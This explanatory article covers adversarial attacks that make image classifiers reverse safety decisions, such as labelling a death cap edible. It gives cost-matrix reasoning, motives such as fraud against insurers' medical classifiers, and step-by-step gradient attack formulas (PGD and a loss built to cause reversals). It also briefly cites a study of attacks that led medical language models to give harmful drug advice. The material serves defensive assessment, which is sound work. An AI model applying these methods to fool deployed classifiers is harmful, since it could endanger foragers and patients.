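# Attacks that reverse the meaning of an image classifier's label, and their effect on automated decisions

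## What it means to reverse a label

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows. Many products act on the label immediately. A foraging app tells its user whether a mushroom is edible, and a driving system slows the car for a sign. Attackers can make a classifier return a wrong label by changing the photograph slightly. Many of these errors don't change what anyone does. A reversal is an error that leads to the opposite of the decision the true label calls for, as when a classifier labels a poisonous mushroom as an edible one.

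The definition mentions decisions as well as labels because, in most systems, labels are treated as opposites only after the classifier has produced its output.

### From a photograph to a piece of advice

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The classifier is nowadays usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose parameters come from training on photographs with known labels. It turns the grid into one score for every label it can return. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, set out the remaining steps. The raw scores z₁ to zₙ, called logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to one:

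pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The classifier then returns the label with the largest share. This last step discards everything except the winner's name.

The running example is an app whose classifier identifies the species of a mushroom from a user's photograph. The app then looks up the species in a table, written beforehand by people, that lists each one as "edible" or "toxic", and advises the user to eat the mushroom or leave it alone. Research on fungi uses much the same design. ImageCLEF's *FungiCLEF 2023*, a public competition, asked entrants for a model that returns a ranked list of species, and its organisers pointed out that toxicity can be crucial to a mushroom picker's decision. *FungiTastic* (2025), a large collection of fungus photographs with standard tests, writes the table as a function d that takes only a species name, where d(y) = 1 if species y is dangerous and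 0 if it is not.

General-purpose chatbots can also serve as the classifier. Quesma, a company that tests such models on its blog, had several of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, return five Latin names for each photograph, with no room for doubts or warnings. In an earlier round, many models had named species well but still made deadly errors, with poisonous species passing as edible. A company blog is weak evidence, but these chatbots were used in the same way as a classifier, supplying only the species names while information about edibility came from another source.

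Some invented numbers show how little has to change. Suppose the app covers three species and the user photographs a death cap, *Amanita phalloides*.

| Species | Table entry | Original photograph: score (share) | Altered photograph: score (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amanita phalloides* | toxic | 4.0 (58%) | 3.7 (44%) |
| *Amanita citrina* | edible | 3.6 (39%) | 3.9 (53%) |
| *Russula delica* | edible | 1.0 (3%) | 1.0 (3%) |

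The alteration changes two scores by 0.3 each. This lowers the death cap's share by only 14 percentage points, but the advice changes from "leave it" to "eat it". The user cannot tell from the advice that the classifier still gave a deadly species a 44% share.

### The opposition lies in the table

The species in that example come from a real dataset. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026), a study of a hidden rule planted in a mushroom detector, uses five classes, three with names that begin with E for edible and two with names that begin with P for poisonous. *Amanita citrina* is labeled E and *Amanita phalloides* P, although both belong to the same genus. (The prefixes are the dataset's own and should not be used to decide what is safe to eat.) Of the twenty ways to mistake one of the five species for another, twelve cross from E to P or back. Ordinary training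 treats the classes as five columns of scores and adds no special penalty for those twelve, so it penalizes confusing the two *Amanita* species as much as confusing two edible species.

Errors of this kind can occur without an attacker. Before any tampering, the detector in that study found and correctly named 81.5% of the death caps, the lowest figure for any of the five species. This figure does not separate the death caps it missed from those it misnamed. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific measure. It reports that the winner of the 2023 competition confused poisonous species with edible ones at a rate of 5.31%, and edible with poisonous at 2.05%.

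Accuracy is a poor guide to these rates. On the public test set of the 2024 competition, Chiu and colleagues' model named 79.0% of the fungi correctly, compared with 70.8% for the first-ranked entry. Yet its penalty for confusing poisonous and edible species was more than twice as high, at 0.165 compared with 0.070. A model can gain accuracy by better distinguishing edible species from each other, or poisonous species from each other, and still do worse at telling poisonous species from edible ones.

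Designers can also give the classifier labels that are themselves opposites, such as edible and poisonous. *Using deep convolutional neural networks to classify poisonous and edible mushrooms* (2022) describes a dataset with just those two labels, containing 200 images of edible mushrooms and 250 of poisonous ones from China. No species appears twice, so the 90 images held back for testing showed species absent from training. With only two labels, every wrong label is a reversal. The user also doesn't get a species name, the one output that a field guide could help to check. Chiu and colleagues took a middle course with a model that names species but is trained with a small added penalty for getting the toxicity wrong.

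For most systems, then, someone judging safety needs the table as well as the classifier. A list of species that look alike is of little use without a list of species that have opposite entries in the table.

### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for the field, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. One example is a photograph of a death cap altered so that the app returns *Amanita citrina*.

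The change to the image can be visible, and the model's output must be wrong, not just different from what a human observer would say. Both points are often misunderstood, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) address them in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. In the mushroom case, the correct label is the species in the basket, whatever a user would say on seeing the altered picture. Experimenters usually can't check the actual object, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that people gave to the clean image as correct and assume that the change is too small to alter the correct label.

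The change is called the perturbation. It may be slightly brighter pixels along the edge of the cap, or a dab of dye that somebody puts on the mushroom before the user photographs it.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. It is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. Elsayed and colleagues set ε at 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel on a mushroom cap with the value 120 could end up anywhere between 88 and 152. People could notice perturbations of that size on a screen, but with unlimited time they would still name the object correctly. A claim that a classifier "resists attack" means little without a stated budget, because a classifier that resists attacks at an ε of 2 may fail at 32.

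An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, so it succeeds if the app calls a head of broccoli anything else. A targeted attack aims for one chosen label. Elsayed and colleagues chose "cabbage" as the target for an image of broccoli. Their procedure searches for an altered image that makes the probability of "cabbage" as high as possible while keeping the perturbation at the fixed ε. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that targeted attacks generally need larger distortions and more time. An attack can also succeed without harming the user. Broccoli and cabbage are both edible, so swapping their labels doesn't change the app's advice.

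The last distinction is how much the attacker knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. An attacker could mount a white-box attack on the mushroom app after obtaining its model file, including the parameters, and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit photographs and read the species names it returns. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows which network design the app uses but not its parameters. White-box tests show the worst case, while black-box attacks are closer to what an ordinary user of the app could attempt.

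### Reversal as an aim

An attacker who wants a reversal can use any label on the other side of the table. This goal is less strict than producing one chosen label but stricter than producing any wrong label. In terms of the function d, the attack succeeds when the original photograph leads to the right entry and the altered photograph leads to the opposite one. The original species name does not have to be correct. If the app mistakes a death cap for another toxic species, its advice is still sound, and an attacker can still reverse it.

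The best available evidence on how often an untargeted attack would reverse a label's meaning by accident concerns ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 photographs that seven different networks all classified correctly. They produced 289,244 adversarial examples that were each made on one network and also fooled another, an effect called transfer. About 71% of these were classified as something that had already been among the top five guesses for the clean photograph. Of those made from pictures of dogs, 84% were classified as another breed of dog.

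For dogs this is reassuring, since confusing two terriers harms nobody, and Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such an error should count as much as a misread road sign. For mushrooms the same tendency could be dangerous. If a perturbed image tends to be classified as a look-alike, and the look-alikes of a toxic species include edible ones, an untargeted attack may reverse the label's meaning without the attacker intending it. This is an inference from experiments on ImageNet, which allowed large perturbations (up to 38 on the 0 to 255 scale for one of the two attacks). Where look-alikes share a table entry, however, most untargeted errors should leave the advice unchanged.

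Attackers can also target the boundary directly. Shamsabadi and colleagues sort the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups by meaning and train their attack to push an image out of its group. They also mention a two-group case, in which 60 types of scene count as private and 305 as non-private. The same method would produce reversals if the two groups were "edible" and "toxic". The 11 groups would not work for this, because one of them contains all food, plants and fungi. Changing a poisonous mushroom's label to that of an edible one would keep the image in the same group, even though the two labels can have very different consequences.

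A label can be reversed in two directions, and the two errors do different kinds of harm. If the app calls a death cap edible, somebody may eat it. A car's software makes the same kind of error when it reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a case that Vassilev and colleagues list among the well-known ones. If the app calls an edible mushroom poisonous, the user throws away good food. In a business, this second error means that a buyer refuses a sound delivery or an alarm stops a production line unnecessarily. FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification* page describes the first error as potentially severe and the second as less dangerous. ImageCLEF's competition rules assign 100 to calling a poisonous specimen edible and 1 to calling an edible specimen poisonous. A table of such numbers is a cost matrix, and the next section explains how to fill one in.

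Errors in the two directions need separate counts, even where one does much less harm than the other, because different attackers want them. A seller of unsafe goods gains when the classifier labels them safe. A rival who wants a grower's crop turned away gains from the less harmful error, in which the classifier labels a safe crop dangerous.

### Similar names for other things

"Semantic inversion" is another descriptive phrase for a reversal, not an established technical term. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for it. It does have one for "label flipping", which sounds similar but is a different attack in which the attacker changes labels in the training data, for instance by marking death caps as edible.

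The term "semantic adversarial example" is the most likely to cause confusion. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced it for images that an attacker may change a great deal, as long as a person still sees the same object. The method shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amount and leaves brightness unchanged, so a green car may turn purple but still looks like a car. The attacker tries up to 1,000 random shifts per image until the label changes, and needs only the model's outputs. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as ship and frog, the attack reduced one standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network hardened against small perturbations scored 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted images brought accuracy back up to 69.1%.

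In "semantic adversarial example", "semantic" describes what the attacker preserves in the picture, whereas in "semantic inversion" it describes what happens to the meaning of the label. One attack can do both, since a colour shift might change the label from "toxic" to "edible". But a colour-shifted frog that is classified as a ship is a semantic adversarial example that doesn't reverse any particular decision. The definition is also harder to apply to mushrooms, because colour helps to tell species apart. An expert may not consider a death cap recoloured with a red cap to be the same object, although a layman would see a mushroom in both pictures.

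"Inversion" by itself usually means running a model backwards. With image generators, it often means finding the internal code from which the generator can reproduce a given picture. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) trains a generator to make images to which a classifier assigns a given label. In *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from brain recordings, inversion recovers a sentence from the list of numbers that encodes its meaning. In privacy research such as *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023), a "model inversion attack" means working back from a model's outputs to the data behind them.

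## Listing the decisions that depend on the label

Whether a wrong label counts as a reversal depends on the decision it affects, so an assessment starts by listing the decisions based on the classifier's labels. For each label, the assessor records the action it leads to, who or what takes that action, how quickly, and how long the action can still be undone.

In the running example, the classifier names a species, the app looks it up, and the user decides whether to cook the mushroom. Perhaps an hour passes between the photograph and the meal, and until then anyone can throw the mushroom away. After the meal, little can be undone. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings*, by Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, describes 39 suspected poisonings by amatoxins, the liver poisons in death caps, in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. Three patients needed liver transplants and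 four died. Cooking does not destroy the poison, and doctors have no standard treatment for it. Vomiting and pain often begin more than six hours after the meal, and laboratory signs of liver damage appear 12 to 36 hours after the meal. A 29-year-old man went to an emergency department, where doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home. He returned the next day and died four days later.

Because this poison acts so slowly, someone has to check the label before the meal. The list should also include everyone the action affects, not just the person holding the phone. In the same outbreak, a couple and their two children, aged eight and six, fell ill after eating foraged mushrooms.

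### Where people already act on labels

People use foraging apps every day, and some have followed wrong labels. Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms* describes a Chinese family who picked mushrooms that looked like *Termitomyces*, a popular edible kind. An app labelled them "non-toxic", and the family ate them. The nine-year-old son felt somewhat better after his mother made him vomit, so he went to bed without seeing a doctor. He was in intensive care the next day and developed acute liver failure, but recovered after eight days in hospital.

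张 and 胡 (2026) describe what is probably the same case in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. Their experts explain that such tools first match the photograph to a species and then look up whether that species is toxic, as in the running example. A deadly white *Amanita* has a ring on its stem and a cup at its base, while a white *Termitomyces* has no ring and a long root-like base. A phone photograph can easily miss these details. ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou. Lékaři varují před houbařením s AI* reports that a Prague hospital treated a patient who had eaten a death cap because an app labelled it edible.

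These were ordinary errors, with no sign of an attacker, but they show that some people eat what an app calls edible. It is harder to say how many do. Anses, the French health and food safety agency, counted 1,923 mushroom poisonings between July and December 2022 (*Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine*, 2023). Thirty of the people involved had used a phone app, up from six in 2021. Some of that increase may come from better records, because poison centres introduced a questionnaire during the 2022 season that asked how people had identified their mushrooms. The figures also leave out everyone who used an app and came to no harm.

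A more recent rise is just as hard to interpret. SeniorActu's *Champignons identifiés par l'IA* reports 211 mushroom poisonings in the French region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, compared with 74 a year earlier. The head of the Bordeaux poison centre links the increase to AI identification, and she may be right, but a good year for mushrooms can also increase poisonings. The Californian outbreak followed unusually heavy rain and very large blooms of *Amanita*, and many patients had mistaken the mushrooms for ones they knew from other countries. California's health department still advised foragers to rely on local experts "rather than apps or websites", according to MeatEater's *California reports unprecedented outbreak of wild mushroom poisonings*.

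In emergency medicine, a label can decide the treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model trained on 386,006 photographs of snakes. The model named the species correctly 96.0% of the time and the genus 99.0%. If a model like this labelled a venomous snake harmless, a doctor might withhold antivenom that the patient needed. The paper also lists obstacles to using AI in emergency departments, including poor connections, difficulty linking models to hospital records, and doctors' distrust of outputs they cannot explain.

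At least one hospital has identified a toxic plant without a specialised system. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 case report from Turkey about a patient who was restless, confused and hallucinating after drinking herbal tea. No botanist was available, so staff used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to identify a seed. Gemini labelled it *Datura stramonium*, a toxic plant, and staff treated the patient accordingly. The patient recovered, and a botanist later confirmed the identification. One published success is little evidence of how often such identifications are wrong, but in this case a doctor acted on a label within hours and without an independent check.

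The list of decisions must be specific to a use, as produce grading shows. *Classification of mushrooms based on AWPF-ResNet18* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one research model both for foragers and for automated grading on mushroom farms. The model was trained and tested on 2,435 images in seven classes, which were six kinds of edible mushroom and a mixture of them. On a farm that grows only those kinds, a wrong label sends a mushroom to the wrong crate. A forager may also find poisonous mushrooms, for which the model has no label. Even without an attack, a foraging app that used the model would give a death cap one of the edible labels unless the app could decline to answer.

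Food-photo logging can carry the same risk if a dose depends on it. Suppose an app names the drink in a photograph, looks up its sugar content and suggests an insulin dose. If the classifier labels a sugar-free drink as a sugary one, the user may inject too much insulin, and the opposite error leads to too little. An assessor of a real product would need to find out whether the user confirms the dose or a pump delivers it automatically, because a pump may leave no time to notice the mistake.

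The last decisions on the list are medical. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of a system that detects certain diabetic eye diseases without a clinician's input. The example below is a research model that separates melanomas from harmless moles, and its label could influence whether a doctor removes a mole.

| Use | Action | Who or what acts | When it becomes hard to undo | Status |
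|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging app | Eat or discard | User | At the meal | Deployed |
| Plant identification after a poisoning | Choose a treatment | Doctor | When treatment starts, or too late without it | Reported clinical case |
| Snake identification | Give or withhold antivenom | Doctor | Within hours | Research |
| Mushroom grading | Accept, sort or reject | Sorting machine | When the goods leave | Research |
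| Food logging with insulin advice | Inject a dose | User or pump | At the injection | Hypothetical example |
| Retinal screening | Refer the patient or not | Screening system | When untreated disease damages sight | Authorised for sale in the US |
| Skin-lesion triage | Remove or leave a mole | Doctor | At surgery, or when a missed cancer spreads | Research model |

### Who gains from a reversal

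Foragers have no reason to fool their own app. The motive for an attack is clearer when one party supplies the image and another pays according to the label. For example, a grower gains if a grading system overrates the crop, and the buyer gains if the system underrates it.

The best-known account of such motives is *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues. They argued that US health care gives many insiders a reason to attack image classifiers. The article draws on experiments that Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained three classifiers on public images. Each classifier had two labels, so every error was a reversal. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and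 one detected melanoma in magnified photographs of skin.

The researchers tried two kinds of attack. One changed pixels throughout the image by amounts too small for a person to see. The other covered part of the image with a conspicuous patch, which they trained once and could then place on any image. They developed each attack using the target model itself (white-box), and again using a separately trained model to see whether it would transfer to the target. This table gives the share of images that the classifiers labelled correctly.

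| Condition | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The least successful attack, the transferred invisible change to skin images, cut accuracy from 87.6% to 37.9%, which means it reversed at least 57% of the diagnoses that had been right. To check that the patches did not work just by hiding part of the picture, the researchers also pasted in patches made from real images of the opposite class. Accuracy then stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. Transferred attacks are less demanding than white-box ones, but the attacker must still be well informed, because the second model had the same network design as the target. Finlayson and colleagues considered this realistic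 for medicine, where most successful systems adapted one of a few public designs.

US insurers pay dermatologists by the procedure. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary operations. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might require a classifier to confirm from a photograph that a mole is malignant before it pays for the removal. A dishonest doctor could then send a photograph of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could catch this by comparing the image with earlier ones, because skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. But a photograph of the right patient's mole, invisibly altered so that the classifier labels it malignant, would pass that test. If the doctor chose only borderline moles, even an expert reviewer would find it hard to show that the label was wrong.

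The doctor in this story does not need to break into anything, since taking and submitting the photograph is part of the job. Other insiders have similar access but different aims. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery after a positive result could alter mildly positive images to look negative. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment so that a program measures smaller tumours. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor who enters specially chosen phrases or codes so that a program will approve an opioid painkiller for a patient who badly needs it, and a list of attackers limited to criminals would leave this doctor out.

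There is much better evidence that people have a motive for this attack than that anyone has carried it out. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 billion for medical fraud and describe the common practice of billing for a more expensive service than the one the doctor provided. But they also say that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The billing scenario requires insurers to base payment on an image classifier's output, and existing frauds need only a different billing code, which is easier than altering an image. The scenario becomes more plausible as insurers block the easier methods. Some ways of fooling a classifier may not clearly count as fraud. For example, researchers have done it by rotating a picture to a particular angle, and a dermatologist could produce the same rotation by turning the camera.

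Later work has extended the list of targets. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) again showed that attacks could change diagnoses for the same three kinds of image. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning System* (2023) gives insurance fraud as a reason to make a healthy lung scan look like COVID-19. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) turns from images to text and lists drug companies and health care providers among those who might benefit. Its attacks led models to recommend ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, and the models could give plausible reasons for wrong advice. These papers strengthen the case that attacks are possible and that someone could profit from them, but they are not evidence that fraudsters already use them.

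### Programs that read the label later

A list of decisions that stops at the first person to see the label can miss the decision that matters most to an attacker. In the billing example, the doctor knows that the mole is harmless and no one in the clinic is misled, but the insurer's software relies on the label and may approve the payment days later.

Such software already exists, at least for text and billing codes. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes programs that compare patients' records with the codes on their bills and flag claims that do not match. A reversed label could weaken this safeguard. If the classifier's false diagnosis appears in both the patient's record and the bill, the program finds no mismatch to flag.

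The assessor therefore has to ask where the system stores each label and which other programs can read it. A mushroom app might save its identifications to a public map of edible species, and another app might later take its suggestions from that map. The wrong label can then reach someone else, even if the first user threw the mushroom away. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, points out that identification apps show only a single name, so the second app may not receive any warning that the identification was uncertain.

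The photograph can also affect a later decision about how to treat someone who ate the mushroom. The experts interviewed by 张 and 胡 advise people who have been poisoned to take leftover mushrooms or clear photographs to the doctor. In California, the health department and mycologists used patients' photographs to identify the western destroying angel, *Amanita ocreata*. If a hospital instead submitted an altered photograph to the same classifier, it could get the same wrong name.

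### Putting a cost on each error

Once the list is complete, a cost matrix records how much harm each error does. Its rows are the true labels, its columns are the labels the classifier assigns, and each cell gives the harm for that pair of labels. The invented example below covers four species and one decision, whether to eat the mushroom. An R marks a reversal.

| True species | Labelled deadly | Labelled mildly toxic | Labelled edible A | Labelled edible B |
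|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 0 | 0 | 1000 (R) | 1000 (R) |
| Mildly toxic | 0 | 0 | 50 (R) | 50 (R) |
| Edible A | 1 (R) | 1 (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Edible B | 1 (R) | 1 (R) | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal cells from top left to bottom right are correct labels and cause no harm. Eight of the twelve possible errors are reversals. Four of these lead someone to eat a toxic mushroom, and four lead someone to throw away an edible one. The other four errors confuse two edible species or two toxic ones, so the advice stays the same.

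The unit of harm here is one wasted edible mushroom. Many people would say a death is far worse than a thousand wasted mushrooms, and an assessor who agrees should raise the number. These numbers are judgements about harm, and the classifier's developers may not be the right people to make them. Writing the numbers down at least lets others see and dispute them.

To compare two classifiers, the assessor multiplies the number of errors in each cell by that cell's harm score and adds up the results. Suppose both classifiers label the same 1,000 photographs. The first makes 10 errors, of which nine confuse the two edible species and one labels a deadly mushroom edible, for a total of 1,000. The second makes 100 errors: 60 confusions between the edible species, 38 edible mushrooms labelled toxic, and two mildly toxic ones labelled edible. Its total is 38 + 2 × 50 = 138. The second classifier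 makes ten times as many errors but does about a seventh of the harm. Comparing accuracy alone would wrongly favour the first, because accuracy counts all errors equally.

The same numbers can show how much doubt should stop someone from eating a mushroom. Suppose the mushroom is either deadly, with probability p, or edible. Eating it has an expected loss of 1000p, and leaving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so eating it is the worse choice when p is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. In the earlier example, the classifier still gave the death cap a share of 44% after the photograph was altered, so an app that used these numbers would have advised against eating it. This calculation treats the classifier's shares as true probabilities, but an attacker can distort them too. When Finlayson and colleagues used white-box attacks with invisible changes, the classifiers gave their wrong diagnoses with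 an average confidence of 100%.

The cells that contain a 1 matter because, without them, an app that called every mushroom toxic would look perfect. On 1,000 edible mushrooms, its false alarms would add up to 1,000, as much as one deadly mushroom labelled edible. False alarms can also do more harm together than separately. Tahiti Infos' *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) describes French poison centres overwhelmed by callers frightened by AI answers about things like yogurt a day past its date. Those answers were text, but a flood of false "toxic" image labels could have the same effect. The director of the Marseille centre says that her only line also serves doctors who urgently need an antidote for a patient in a coma. Counting each false alarm as 1 accounts for the discarded food but not for the delay to that patient.

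The zeros for confusing the two toxic species depend just as much on the decision. They are right for someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom, because either label means not eating it. Suppose instead that someone has already eaten it, and that the hospital admits patients urgently for the deadly species but only observes them for the other three. Confusing the deadly species with the mildly toxic one, in either direction, is now a reversal, but confusing the mildly toxic species with an edible one no longer is. The matrix for this decision has six reversals instead of eight, and four of the six were also reversals in the first matrix.

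The cost of labelling the deadly species mildly toxic might now be 500, because the hospital loses treatment time. Brandecker and colleagues note that US hospitals do not routinely stock silibinin, one of the drugs doctors use against amatoxins, and have to obtain it through a special programme. A doctor who believes the mushroom was only mildly toxic has no reason to order it. The cost of the opposite error might be 5, for an unnecessary hospital stay. An app whose labels guide both foragers and doctors therefore needs two cost matrices, one for eating and one for treatment.

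## How a changed image reverses the label

A cost matrix shows which errors do the most harm, and so which ones an attacker might want to cause. To cause a particular error, the attacker has to know which pixels to change and in which direction. An attacker with white-box access can calculate both with the same mathematics that developers use to train the classifier.

### Following the gradient

During training, a program compares the classifier's output with the correct label and expresses the mismatch as a number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, or how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly, and uses it to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, calculates the gradient for the pixel values and adjusts those.

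Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, set out the standard formulas. The loss for a photograph X and a label y is

J(X, y) = −log p(y | X)

where p(y | X) is the share that the classifier gives to that label. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wrong label they want, written t. In the earlier example with three species, the target for the death cap was *Amanita citrina*. Its share was 39% on the original photograph, which is a loss of 0.94, and 53% on the altered one, a loss of 0.63. Lowering the loss and raising the target's share are the same thing.

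At each step, the attack calculates the gradient of J(X, t) for every pixel value. It then moves each value by a small fixed amount, α, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with little influence moves as far as one with a lot. If a value is now further than ε from where it started, the attack puts it back at the limit. This operation, called clipping or projection, keeps the perturbation within its budget. The next step starts from the altered photograph:

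Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, t)) )

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and took ten steps for a budget of 8. Their targeted version set t to the label with the lowest predicted probability, but t can be any label. Methods of this kind are usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). An untargeted attack uses the same loop but replaces t with the true label and the minus sign with a plus, so that each step makes the true label less likely.

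For a reversal, any label with the opposite table entry will do, so the loss can use the combined share of all those labels:

J(X) = −log Σ p(k | X), summed over every label k with d(k) ≠ d(y)

Here y is the true species and d is the table that marks each species as dangerous or not. The gradient of this loss is an average of the gradients for the separate labels, weighted by each label's portion of the combined share. In the three-species example, *Amanita citrina* has 39% and *Russula delica* has 3%, so *Amanita citrina* gets about 93% of the weight in the first step. The opposite label that already has the largest share therefore gets the most weight, and the attacker needs no knowledge of mushrooms beyond the table.

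A high combined share does not guarantee a reversal. If the death cap has 40% and two edible species have 30% each, the edible labels total 60% but the app still returns "death cap". An attacker therefore has to check which label the app returns. The attacker can instead run a separate targeted attack for each opposite label and keep any that works.

### A linear example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier much simpler than a neural network. Suppose it has two labels, "toxic" and "edible", and takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the photograph has 150,528 in all, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by its own weight, then sums the results and a constant. A total above zero means "toxic". The classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the total, so a total of +1.0 gives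 a probability of 73%.

The gradient of the score for each pixel value is just that value's weight. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every value with a positive weight and brightens every value with a negative one. If each value moves by ε, every move lowers the score, and the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose the average absolute value of the weights is 0.001. The sum in brackets is then 150.5, and a change too small to notice in any single pixel is enough to reverse the label.

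| Change to each value | Shift in score | New score | Probability of "toxic" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.00 | 73.1% | Toxic |
| 1/255 | 0.59 | +0.41 | 60.1% | Toxic |
| 2/255 | 1.18 | −0.18 | 45.5% | Edible |
| 4/255 | 2.36 | −1.36 | 20.4% | Edible |

A change of 2/255 moves a pixel value from, for example, 120 to 122 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.000008, but the shifts add up because there are 150,528 of them, all in the same direction.

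Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. If every weight has the same size and the attacker chooses each direction by tossing a coin, most of the pushes cancel out. The typical shift is then about 0.003, which is smaller by a factor of 388 (the square root of 150,528). This is why a classifier can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against a much fainter perturbation that someone has calculated. With real photographs, the attacker gets slightly less than the full shift, because a black pixel can't get any darker.

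### Where deep networks differ

In the linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so one step of size ε is the best possible attack. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the photograph changes, so a direction that lowers the loss at first may stop lowering it, or start raising it, a little further on. The attack therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

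Kurakin and colleagues compared one large step with many small ones on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a network called Inception v3. A single untargeted step roughly halved the network's accuracy even at an ε of 2, and raising ε as high as 32 lowered it little further. Repeated small steps toward the least likely label made the network misclassify most of the photographs even at low values of ε. Neither method is guaranteed to succeed. The steps can reach a point where no further small change helps the attack, even though a different series of steps would have worked, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a label is safe.

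Researchers still disagree about why deep networks are so easy to fool. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes two common explanations. One is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so small changes add up, as in the example above. The other is that networks learn patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the label, and that attacks alter those patterns.

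Their own experiments suggest that people can see some of the altered patterns after all. A perturbation made with one network looks like noise, but shapes appeared when they averaged many. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, made using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. For one untargeted attack, people who saw only the averaged perturbation chose the correct one of 20 classes 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. These perturbations resembled a negative of the object and partly cancelled it out. Targeted attacks more often added features of the target class. On this account, an attack that changes a death cap's label to *Amanita citrina* would faintly add some of the features the network uses to recognise that species.

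The part of the perturbation that covered the object cut average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, while the part that covered the background cut it only to between 61% and 69%. A cropped or plain background would therefore not remove the problem.

### Whether opposite meanings are harder to reach

Intuitively, an attacker should find it harder to turn a label into its opposite than into something similar. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*. For each ImageNet label, they chose the most and least similar other labels as targets. They measured similarity in four ways, three of which used language or image-text models to turn label names into lists of numbers that could be compared. They ran five attacks on three networks (MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2-B0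 and ResNet50V2).

The table gives the share of photographs that received the exact target label when CLIP, a model that matches images to text, chose the targets. Each range spans the results for the three networks.

| Attack | Similar target | Distant target |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGM) | 12–27% | 0–1% |
| Search for the smallest sufficient change (C&W) | 26–47% | 1–9% |
| Gradient estimated from outputs (SPSA) | 20–36% | 0–1% |
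| Repeated steps with momentum (MIM) | 94–100% | 80–100% |
| Repeated steps (PGD) | 99–100% | 99–100% |

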